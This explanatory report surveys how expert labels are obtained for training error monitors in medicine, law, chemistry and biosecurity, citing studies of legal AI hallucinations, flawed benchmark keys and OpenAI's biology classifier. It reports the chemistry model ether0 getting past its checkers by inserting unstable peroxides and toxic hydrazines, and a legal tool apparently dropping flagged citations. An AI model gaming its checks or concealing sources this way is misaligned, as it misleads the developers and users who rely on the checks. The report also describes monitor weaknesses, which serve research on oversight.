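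Huang and colleagues attribute the low precision to the rarity of errors in the dataset. Missing labels could also contribute, since some of the checker's apparent false alarms may be real errors that were never labeled. Precision was between 47% and 56% on a more balanced subset that five clinicians double-checked. That subset differs from the full dataset in both error prevalence and label quality, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

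The checker also failed to find errors that clinicians had marked, so missing labels do not explain the low recall. Finding errors is difficult partly because the literature seldom addresses a chatbot's claim directly. For example, an answer may give an adult dose of ibuprofen as 400 mg, while the retrieved passage gives 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. Only 14.5% of the passages from the best search method were suitable in every respect that Huang and colleagues assessed. Searching the live web instead lowered recall from 26% to 17%, and letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer did not raise it.

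Developers can avoid searching for errors by starting from statements they already know to be true or false. In *MedHal*, Mehenni and Zouaq (2025) turned the right and wrong options in medical exam questions into true and false statements. They also swapped details between patients' notes and had a model insert contradictions into summaries. This gave them more than 300,000 training examples, compared with a few hundred in the carefully made datasets they reviewed. But a chatbot's answer may be a page of sound advice with one wrong dose. The exam statements give a monitor little practice at finding such an error, because each is a single sentence and half of them are false.

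### Checking notes against a record

The search for errors is narrower when a model summarises a document. An annotator checking a consultation note only has to decide whether the transcript supports each sentence. They can also look through the transcript for important statements missing from the note, which is a much more definite task than deciding what an answer to an open question should have mentioned.

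For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes for unsupported statements and omissions. GPT-4 had written the notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors read each note, and a senior clinician resolved their differences. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) contained relevant information that the notes had left out. The doctors judged that 44% of the unsupported sentences could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 17% of the omissions.

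The senior clinician resolved only differences between the two doctors, so an error that both missed would have been counted as correct text. The 1.47% rate is also an average over 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures. One procedure produced 54 unsupported sentences in 25 notes, while a simpler prompt produced 9. Rates vary even more across studies of medical summaries, and *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, cites a range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

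Chung and colleagues had 25 clinicians label 13,290 statements about 100 patients as supported by the record, not supported or not addressed, with three clinicians labelling each statement. The work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label. At the $150 an hour assumed in the earlier budget, it would cost about $243,000.

The clinicians agreed far more about sound statements than about errors. On the 3,402 statements that at least one clinician labelled "not supported", agreement was only 31% to 34%, depending on the type of text. Agreement is bound to be lower on statements selected because someone objected to them. But with three labellers, a two-to-one split leaves one agreeing pair out of three, so these figures mean the clinicians were rarely unanimous that a statement was unsupported, even though they had the record to check it against.

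Chung and colleagues settled most labels by a majority vote of three physicians, and other physicians reviewed only the 478 statements that the first three could not settle. This means that two physicians who overlook a contradiction can outvote the one who found it. Majority voting works well if the lone objector is usually wrong, but when reviewers are searching for errors, the objector may be the only one who found a real error.

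*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement. Twelve physicians graded the risk in 840 model outputs, including summaries of radiology reports and Spanish translations of hospital notes. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.848 for the four-level risk grade and 0.754 for a verdict of safe or unsafe. Both figures are based on only the 90 outputs that more than one physician read.

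The design probably made agreement easier. Aali and colleagues had models write each output at an accuracy level chosen at random from four, so serious errors were common and chance agreement was low. The dataset therefore can't show how often models make such errors in ordinary use.

In one of the six tasks, physicians judged answers to medication questions from their own knowledge, without a source text, and alpha was 0.904. Having a source text therefore doesn't explain the high agreement either. Alpha was lowest, at 0.560, when they compared a patient's message with a one-sentence summary of it, perhaps because they disagreed about what so short a summary could leave out. Each figure is based on only 15 outputs.

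A record can also be wrong or incomplete. Doctors who wrote the original hospital summaries in Chung and colleagues' data knew things that the available notes left out, so a statement that the record did not address could still be true. It is more dangerous to label a false statement "supported", which will happen if a summary repeats an outdated diagnosis that staff copied from one note to the next, as they sometimes do.

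## Checking legal answers

Legal answers usually cite the cases and statutes they rely on, so a lawyer can check an answer against those texts. The lawyer asks whether a cited case exists, whether it says what the answer claims, whether it is still good law in the relevant jurisdiction, and whether it supports the conclusion. A database lookup can usually settle whether a case exists. It helps less with checking what the case says and how later courts treated it, and hardly at all with checking whether the conclusion follows.

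### One answer, four checks

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an answer from Lexis+ AI, a research tool sold by LexisNexis, about drivers who can't show identification. According to the answer, police may search places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. The answer described *Arturo D.*, in which the court upheld such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez*, 8 Cal. 5th 353.

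That citation gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page, so a program can look it up. *Lopez* is a real case, so the answer passes. A missing entry would be strong evidence that a case was invented, but not proof, because no database is complete. Invented cases also get into the databases when judges quote them in their opinions, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the databases display them.

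The next step is to check what the court wrote in *Lopez*. A program can confirm the court and the date, search the opinion for a quotation, and find that it discusses *Arturo D.* But someone has to read the opinion to learn that the court overruled that older case. Matching words can also mislead when a court is reporting someone else's statement. A research tool from Westlaw, LexisNexis's main rival, wrote that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life. Those words are in the opinion, but the court was describing an announcement by the defendant, which ran the game.

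To check whether a case is still good law, lawyers use a citator, a database of how later decisions treated earlier ones. The best known in the US are LexisNexis's Shepard's and Westlaw's KeyCite. A monitor that checks only the cited case will find no problem here, because *Lopez* is the newer decision and *Arturo D.* is the overruled one. Citator warnings are also coarse. A red flag in KeyCite means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point in the answer. Sometimes an answer has no citation to check. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool stated rules from overruled cases without citing them, and they suspect that the tool was removing red-flagged citations.

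Whether a case is binding depends on where the legal question arises. *Lopez* binds courts in California, but a Texas court could decline to follow it. A labeller who doesn't know where the user is therefore can't fully label the answer.

Finally, *Lopez* does not support the conclusion, since the court decided the opposite. Anyone who has read the opinion can see that, but other answers require more judgement. Lexis+ AI wrote that the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had not settled what employees must prove when they claim retaliation for taking medical leave. It cited real cases on both sides. Magesh and colleagues labelled the answer a hallucination because one of the cases was the appeals court's own recent decision, while the others were older rulings from lower courts. Labelling such an answer requires knowing which court outranks which and deciding whether the recent decision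 settled the point.

### Correctness and grounding

Magesh and colleagues gave answers separate labels for correctness and for grounding in sources. An answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal, and any false statement made it incorrect. They then labelled each correct answer as grounded, misgrounded or ungrounded. For example, the answer that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is correct. It is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

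"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counts an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded (it cites a source that doesn't support its claim), incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded (it doesn't cite a source for its key claims), and accurate only if it is both correct and grounded. A monitor trained on correctness alone would learn to pass an answer that correctly says the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda*, and a lawyer who copied that answer into a brief would cite a case that has nothing to do with marriage.

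Computer scientists often use "grounded" differently, to mean that an answer follows the documents the model was given. If the search step retrieves a case from the wrong state and the model summarises it faithfully, the answer is grounded in that sense but misgrounded under the legal definition. A developer who combines datasets that use the two definitions will train a monitor on contradictory labels.

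Under this scheme, incorrect answers got no grounding label, so the labels alone don't show whether a false statement came with a source that contradicted it, an irrelevant source or no source.

### The Stanford test of 2024

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. The set included bar exam questions, recent changes in the law, points on which courts disagree, and questions with a false premise. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, GPT-4 and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024. They tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also owned by Thomson Reuters, in late May.

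Reference answers for many questions came from published answer keys and court records. For 20 questions about legal doctrines, the researchers relied on their own knowledge of law. One of three people labelled each answer by hand. A fourth person, who had only the written guide and had not discussed the task with the others, relabelled a random sample of 48 answers. The new labels matched the original ones on 85.4% of the final outcomes (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated), with a kappa of 0.77. That is high for expert labels, but with only 48 answers, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 73% to 93%.

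The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, with no legal database | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI kept its rate down largely by not answering. Westlaw's rate was partly due to the length of its answers, because a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

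Magesh and colleagues also found that reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, often when the documents it had retrieved seemed relevant. A database lookup would probably miss many of these errors, because the cited cases exist and may still be good law.

The vendors have changed these tools since the test. LexisNexis released a second version soon afterward. But in June 2026, UNC Law Library still gave the hallucination rate for such tools as 17% to 33%, citing the study's 2025 journal version.

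Labels can also go out of date. Ask Practical Law AI answered that in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the law can stop a person under a domestic-violence restraining order from buying a gun. The researchers labelled this a hallucination because the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban on such people possessing guns. In June 2024, about two months after the test, the Supreme Court reversed that decision. The statement is now correct, although the article the tool cited contradicted it at the time. Legal labels therefore need dates, and developers who reuse old labels have to check whether the law has changed.

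### What the vendors objected to

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected in *AI on Trial* that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI to research cases and statutes, though it was not built for that and draws only on the company's practice guides. The researchers answered that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to the Westlaw tool three times. The company then granted access, and LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported the result, which was worse for Thomson Reuters than the original.

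Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). This could be true even though the study found 42%, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions. They say their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use, since only the vendors know what customers ask. But outsiders can't compare the two numbers without the company's questions and labelling rules.

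Another objection concerned the labels. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, argued that people should talk about "errors" instead of "hallucinations" and consider how much harm each one does. Dahn heads product management for Westlaw and has an interest in the matter, but the criticism is reasonable. The labelling guide counted any false statement as incorrect "whether material to the response or not", and a citation with the year off by one also counted as incorrect. A separate label for severity would have let readers distinguish a wrong year from a holding (the court's decision on the legal question) reported as its opposite.

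LexisNexis had less to complain about, and its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) advertised the comparison with Ask Practical Law AI. But the company had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Magesh and colleagues argue that this holds only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also meet that definition. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by another judge.

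### Labels from court records

Labelling by hand limited the Stanford test to 202 questions. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, took most of its labels from existing records and so could run more than 800,000 queries. The study sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of US federal courts and asked four general-purpose models questions such as which court decided a case, who wrote the opinion, and whether it affirmed or reversed the lower court. A program compared each reply with court metadata or the text of the opinion. The pooled error rate on tasks with a recorded answer ranged from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models dated from 2023 and worked without a legal database.

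Such labels are consistent and easy to produce, partly because Dahl and colleagues removed difficult cases, such as decisions that reversed only part of a ruling and Shepard's entries that were neutral about an earlier case. Their main test of whether a case exists used only real cases, so a model that always answered yes would get a perfect score.

Five of the 14 tasks, including stating the central holding of a case, had no record that could supply a correct answer to check against. For these, Dahl and colleagues asked each model the same question twice and had GPT-4 decide whether the two replies contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be false. This gives only a minimum error rate, because a model that repeats the same mistake passes. So the checking is weakest for questions about what a case decided, where Westlaw's tool made some of its worst errors.

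### Rubrics written by lawyers

No court record contains the right answer to whether a client should settle a dispute. Lawyers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for what a good answer should or should not contain. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes 500 legal tasks with 9,092 such criteria, all written by people with a law degree. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to 10, and negative weights penalise faults such as discussing a section of the tax code that doesn't apply. A grader marks each criterion as met or not met.

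A second expert reviewed the finished rubrics and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria across law and finance. That expert only accepted or rejected each criterion, so the figure doesn't show whether two lawyers would have written the same list. Agreement was lower when two experts used the rubrics to grade answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. Their kappa was 0.589, which corresponds to agreement on roughly 80% of the criteria if about half were met. This figure also combines law and finance, so lawyers alone may agree more or less often.

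Disagreement was this high even though Akyürek and colleagues had told the experts to write objective criteria that most readers would apply in the same way. They had also encouraged the experts to hint at the jurisdiction in their questions, partly to make the rubrics less subjective.

Another weakness of rubrics as labels for a monitor is that they cover only what their author thought of. An answer could cite an invented case and lose no points if no criterion concerns that citation. Farrow and colleagues found the same problem with checklists for medical answers.

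Neither PRBench nor the Stanford test measures how often lawyers agree on questions that the law leaves open. Disagreements among judges suggest that lawyers would agree much less often on these questions. In *United States v. Haymond* (2019), nine Supreme Court justices read the same briefs and split 4–1–4. Adding more labellers would not produce a correct answer to a question like that.

A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by narrowing the question. Magesh and colleagues included 19 questions on points where federal appeals courts disagree. Each question has a definite answer because it names the court. If that court hasn't ruled, a labeller can still check whether the answer correctly describes the law as unsettled. Lexis+ AI failed such a check when its answer about medical leave reported a disagreement that a binding decision had already resolved.

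### What an expert-labelled contract dataset costs

Contract review has one of the few published cost estimates for expert legal labels. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes 510 commercial contracts in which law students marked 13,101 clauses of 41 kinds, such as those on governing law or uncapped liability. Each student had 70 to 100 hours of training before labeling and followed more than 100 pages of rules. Three more people verified each label.

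Hendrycks and colleagues put the value of this work at over $2 million. They based this on at least four readings of each of 9,283 pages, at five to ten minutes a page and $500 an hour. Those figures give $1.5 million to $3.1 million, or about $120 to $240 per marked clause. The $500 rate is what a lawyer at a large firm might charge a client, not what the project paid its students. At the $150 an hour assumed in the earlier budgets, the same hours would cost about $460,000 to $930,000, excluding training.

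The money would buy labels for the simpler part of the job, because the students only marked where a clause was. Hendrycks and colleagues describe judging whether a clause is a bad risk for a particular client as work for experienced lawyers.

Even these labels were inconsistent in places, which is partly why *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal language tests, left out CUAD. Some labels for the parties to a contract contain only a company's name, while others contain a long phrase, such as "together, Blackwell and Munksgaard shall be referred to as 'the Publishers'". CUAD's scoring counts a match only if the model's text and the label share at least half of their combined distinct words. A model that marked only "Blackwell and Munksgaard" would share three words out of eleven and be scored as wrong. Researchers still use the labels as a reference, for example in *ContractEval* (2025),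 which tests how well language models find risky clauses.

### Court orders as free labels

Judges also label AI errors, at no cost to the developer. When someone files a brief with an invented case, the opposing lawyer or the judge may look it up, and the judge may write an order identifying what was false. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database collects these decisions and lists who used the AI, which tool it was, what was wrong and what penalty followed. Its entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lists ten fabricated cases. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford explains that the database sorts errors into fabricated cases, false quotations, misrepresented cases and outdated cases. These categories roughly match the first three checks.

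The collection had about 712 decisions worldwide in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI. Vaquill AI's separate *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* lists 582 US decisions from 2024 to that date that involved a lawyer. Most of the other US decisions probably concern people who represented themselves.

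These labels are unusually reliable for the errors they cover, because the judge had a reason to check and the accused party usually had a chance to respond. It is less certain that AI caused each error, because Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

The database's counts are weak evidence of how common errors are. A rising count could reflect more use of AI, more careful checking by opponents, or both. The database contains only errors that somebody caught and a judge wrote about. It leaves out false citations that nobody looked up, those a lawyer removed before filing, and almost everything that never reaches a court, including contracts and advice to clients. A brief that drew no complaint may still contain errors, so it can't safely serve as an example of a correct one. The same is true of an unflagged section of a medical answer.

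The errors that judges catch are also likely to be the easy ones. Anyone with database access can discover within minutes that a case doesn't exist, while finding a misread holding requires reading the opinion. Reasoning errors are even rarer in court orders about AI mistakes. If a brief draws the wrong conclusion from real cases, the judge rejects the argument, as happens to human lawyers every day, and the ruling may never mention AI. If a monitor were trained mainly on court orders, its training examples would mostly be invented citations, which a database lookup can already find. Very few would be the reasoning errors that contributed to most of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations.

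## Checking chemistry answers

A developer can check many chemistry claims without a chemist's opinion. For example, software can confirm that a formula matches a name. The table gives a harmless example of each kind of check, with a rough cost.

| Check | Example | Cost | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 2.00 g of salicylic acid can give at most 2.61 g of aspirin | Under a second | A correct sum for the wrong reaction |
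| Structure software | A drawing of a drug molecule has a carbon atom with five bonds | Under a second | A valid structure that nobody can make |
| Database | Benzoic acid melts at about 122 °C | Seconds | A wrong entry, or one for another form of the substance |
| Literature | A paper reports an 85% yield | Minutes to hours of a chemist's time | A yield that other laboratories can't reproduce |
| Experiment | A chemist runs the reaction and weighs the product | Hours to days, plus materials | An impure product, or a result that depends on one laboratory's conditions |

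The easiest checks are narrow. RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, reads molecules written as lines of text (ethanol is "CCO") and rejects those with impossible bonding. It would accept a chain of ten oxygen atoms because each atom has the right number of bonds, even though the molecule would fall apart. *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (2026) lists other properties that such software can check directly. These include similarity to a given molecule and a score for resemblance to known drugs, though a high score doesn't show that a molecule works as a drug.

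### Molecules that got past the checker

ether0 is a language model that answers chemistry questions with a molecule or a reaction. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, trained it on 640,730 questions. The model tried several answers to each question, an automatic checker marked them right or wrong, and training made the right ones more likely. The checker did the work of a labeller.

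One task was to propose a molecule with a given formula, and another was to change a molecule to make it more or less soluble in water. Narayanan and colleagues tried to rule out absurd molecules with handwritten rules, machine-learning models and drug-likeness scores. The model got past these checks by inserting peroxides, which contain two linked oxygen atoms, to reach the required number of oxygens. It also added hydrazines, which contain two linked nitrogen atoms, to increase solubility. These answers met the stated criteria, but peroxides are often unstable and many hydrazines are toxic.

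The check that replaced these methods breaks a proposed molecule into its rings and small groups of neighbouring atoms, and accepts it only if every piece occurs in a large collection of molecules that chemists have made. It therefore rejects any molecule with a new kind of ring, and it can accept a combination of familiar pieces that nobody could assemble. Answers that passed also contained too many nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but usually undesirable in drugs. Late in training, Narayanan and colleagues added a bonus for correct answers that avoided nitro groups and several other unwanted features.

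Some of the checkers were models. When ether0 proposed a way to make a molecule, a program checked that the ingredients were on sale, and a model called Molecular Transformer predicted what they would produce. On a separate test of reaction outcomes, Molecular Transformer predicted the right product only 64.1% of the time. It may do better on the synthesis questions, which Narayanan and colleagues built from well-established types of reaction, but a bad route can still pass if it makes a mistake. Another model estimated solubility. The synthesis and solubility tasks together supplied about 29% of the questions.

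For properties that software can't predict accurately, such as scent, Narayanan and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions with answers from laboratory measurements. They had only about 16,000 of these.

Checkers can also reject correct answers. QFANG, the model described in *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025), writes laboratory procedures. Its checker compares each step with a recorded procedure and counts a step as wrong if it uses a different name for the same thing. *BioMedGPT-Mol* (2025) rewards a synthesis plan for matching the starting materials in a reference solution, although chemists can often make a molecule in several ways.

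Partial credit causes the opposite problem, because it can reward a wrong answer. *Logos* (2026) describes a molecular design model that earns some reward for a structure close to the correct one. That helps with training, but a small change in structure can make a very different substance. Methanol has only one carbon and two hydrogen atoms fewer than ethanol, yet it is far more poisonous. A developer who reuses such rewards as error labels should count only exact matches as correct. Mismatches may need further review, especially if the question has several good answers.

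### Wrong keys in Humanity's Last Exam

When no program can check an answer, developers often compare it with an expert's answer key. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from specialists in many subjects. In 2025 FutureHouse, the research organisation behind ether0, used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published research. It found about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set.

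The exam's organisers did their own review and got a lower figure. An updated version of their paper, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports expert disagreement with the answer keys of 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Counting every question with even one dissenting reviewer would give 25%, so part of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from how each audit settled disagreements. Checking against the literature can also make a correct answer look wrong if it comes from unpublished laboratory work. The organisers have since announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to keep revising.

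The way the questions were collected made wrong answer keys likely. Contributors competed for shares of a $500,000 prize pool, and a question qualified only if leading AI models failed it, which they were almost certain to do if its key was wrong. If contributors submitted 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models could answer 80% of the other 950, the filter would keep 190 sound questions and all 50 with wrong keys. The share of wrong keys would rise from 5% to 21%. Human reviewers could have removed some of the questions with wrong keys, but they did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

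Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, audited the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. Reviewers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that ran the audit, then passed 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams separately proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, and the reviewers settled on a final version of 1,143 of them. Some of these had a fault only in the worked solution, not in the answer key. The exam's other 689 questions remain uncertain.

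Worked solutions were the weakest part of the chemistry questions. Among the questions that did not pass unchanged, 67% had a valid answer, but 70% had an invalid worked solution. A developer who used those solutions as examples of sound reasoning would train a monitor on errors.

Simple arithmetic was enough to expose an error in one chemistry question about a group of three protein molecules with lipids attached. The masses in the question could not add up to the stated total. With the corrected values, three proteins and three 1,501-dalton lipids have a total mass of 101,553 daltons.

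The corrections raised the models' scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33% to 43% on the full set of text-only questions, and from 14% to 52% on those with a corrected question or answer. Part of the rise may be circular, because the reviewers had seen models' answers when they decided which answer keys to change.

A wrong key can also mislead a monitor that uses it as a reference. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 with a wrong or unphysical answer. They then tested how false keys affect seven language models acting as monitors. When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the monitors flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true key. When a false key contradicted a sound solution, they flagged it 58 points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged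 cases, the monitor blamed a correct step in the middle of the working.

### How often specialists agreed on GPQA

GPQA, an older benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gives an idea of how often specialists agree on hard questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises its validation. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field, who had web access and spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question, chose it 34% of the time.

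Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25% agreement. Corrected for chance, 65% agreement is (0.65 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.53, which is well below the usual target of 0.8. This figure covers all three sciences, so chemists alone may have done better or worse.

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. It includes only questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This filter is much safer than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, because a wrong answer in the key gets through only if two experts independently choose the same wrong option as the question's writer. But it also removes questions on which experts disagree, so Diamond can't be used to measure how often they do.

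### What still needs a chemist

A developer can use checkable labels to train a monitor to recognise impossible structures, formulas that don't match the compound's name, faulty arithmetic and wrong products of well-known reactions. For many of these errors, the developer could run the software directly and use the monitor mainly to find the claims to check in a page of prose.

A correct final answer does not prove that the reasoning behind it was sound. The formula C₃H₆O fits both acetone and propanal, so a model that recalls acetone and checks only the formula has not ruled out propanal. For *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), six chemists with PhDs checked 99 AI-written solutions for shortcuts of this kind. They found such shortcuts in 33% of the solutions, a high figure partly because the sample deliberately included many suspect solutions.

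A panel of three language models flagged 31% of the solutions, almost as many as the chemists did, but it caught only 44% of the shortcuts the chemists marked. The published percentages imply that about 14 of its 30 flags matched the chemists' verdicts. Only one chemist labelled each solution, so some mismatches may come from chemists' mistakes.

Reaction mechanisms, the step-by-step accounts of which bonds break and form, are especially hard to check automatically. Water can split an ester into an acid and an alcohol by breaking either of two carbon–oxygen bonds. The products are the same, so a checker that compares products would accept either mechanism. Chemists can tell the mechanisms apart by using water with a heavy isotope of oxygen and tracing where the isotope ends up, but a labeller has to know about such experiments.

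Labelling each step is also difficult for experts. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether a physics answer was correct and 86% on whether the working contained an error, but only 43% on which step had the first error. Giving monitors the true answer raised their recall by 30 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers, but showed no sign of helping when the answer was right and the reasoning was faulty.

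ether0's training data can't supply the missing labels, because the model that screened its reasoning had instructions not to assess the accuracy of scientific claims. *Autonomous Chemical Mechanistic Discovery through Agentic Reasoning and Validation* (2026) describes a system for studying mechanisms that did use expert review, for 28,000 pairs of ranked answers. But a ranking records only which answer is better, and both could be wrong.

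Laboratory safety advice depends on details that structure software ignores, such as the order in which chemicals are mixed. Chemists dilute strong acid by adding it slowly to water, because water poured into concentrated acid can boil and spatter, but the ingredients and product are the same either way. ether0's 5,687 safety questions cover the hazards of compounds, not how to handle them. A chemist has to check the handling steps, notice missing warnings, and judge whether the advice suits the quantity and equipment. A separate harm label covers whether a model should have given the instructions at all.

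A chemist reading an untested procedure can judge only whether it looks plausible. Finding out whether it works takes an experiment. At the $150 an hour assumed in the earlier budgets, an eight-hour day in the laboratory costs $1,200 before materials, as much as 48 ten-minute readings. Most developers could afford to test only a few procedures, so it makes sense to label the rest "plausible but untested". Labelling them "correct" would teach a monitor to pass any procedure that looks plausible.

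## Marking dangerous requests in biology and chemistry

An experiment can show whether a laboratory procedure works, but judging whether a chatbot should have explained it requires a harm label. In biology, the same knowledge is often useful for both medicine and weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

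A harm label records both a technical judgement and a policy. A biologist can estimate how much an answer would help someone make a weapon, but someone also has to decide how much help is too much and how many vaccine researchers it is acceptable to turn away. Labellers can misjudge the science or misread the policy. If they all apply a bad policy correctly, their labels will agree, so comparing them won't reveal the problem.

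### What the policy has to decide

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says the company's models should give the general public high-level explanations but withhold step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting. Two answers on the same topic can therefore get different labels depending on their detail, and the labeller has to judge when an explanation becomes specific enough to act on.

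The same text can also be acceptable for one user and not for another. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it was planning a programme for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence, who would get detailed answers to dual-use questions but still no help with weapons.

Developers can have labellers record what a text contains and use a separate rule to decide whether to block it. If the policy changes, they can change the rule without asking biologists to reread everything. But if a new policy splits an old category in two, someone has to relabel everything in that category.

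Developers and researchers have described three main ways to produce harm labels. Biologists can sort text into a taxonomy, specialists can write prompts and keep the ones they agree on, or a model can generate examples from written rules.

### Biologists apply a taxonomy

OpenAI consulted biosecurity experts and drew up a taxonomy of biological content for the agent. The table paraphrases its most important classes.

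| Class | What it covers | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use | Refuse |
| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that would meaningfully advance practical work on self-replicating agents, including work on vaccines and drugs | Give no detailed, actionable help |
| Low-risk dual-use biology | General explanations that would not directly equip someone for laboratory work | Answer in general terms |

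A question about how vaccines train the immune system belongs in the last class. Harder cases depend on how one reads words such as "meaningfully" and "directly", and two biologists could easily read them differently.

The taxonomy guides a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier first checks whether a text concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model assigns the text to a class and determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI tested the stages separately, with different kinds of label.

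| Stage | What it has to detect | Test labels | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology, among all other topics | Synthetic labels on text resembling real traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization or high-risk dual-use content, among other biology | Biologists' labels on deliberately hard cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

This division saves expert time. Deciding whether a text is about biology takes no special training, so synthetic labels, presumably assigned by a model, are probably good enough. Low precision does little harm at this stage, because a false alarm only sends the text to the reasoning monitor.

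A miss is more serious because the text skips the reasoning monitor, although the system checks the conversation again at later points. The 96% recall covers all biology, from gardening to genetics, so it doesn't show how many of the 4% that the classifier misses are dangerous requests.

The reasoning monitor had a harder test, which included dangerous texts that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. Its recall on more typical dangerous requests may well be higher. The precision depends on how many of the examples were dangerous, which the card doesn't report. If half of them were, the monitor flagged about 46% of the rest. That rate would be too high for ordinary biology homework, but a biologist might also hesitate over these cases.

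OpenAI's biologists labelled every example by hand and "cross calibrated" their labels, which presumably means that they compared judgements and agreed on a common standard. The card doesn't report how often they disagreed beforehand, so readers can't tell how many of the monitor's errors were on examples the biologists had disagreed about.

Calibration also can't make OpenAI's standard the right one. The company acknowledges that its policy may conflict with expert assessments, because experts don't fully agree on dual-use technologies, and that some high-risk content may get through as a result. It considers this risk small because the policy errs on the side of blocking. That is a reasonable answer to experts who find the policy too strict, but it is less reassuring if an expert sees danger in something the policy allows.

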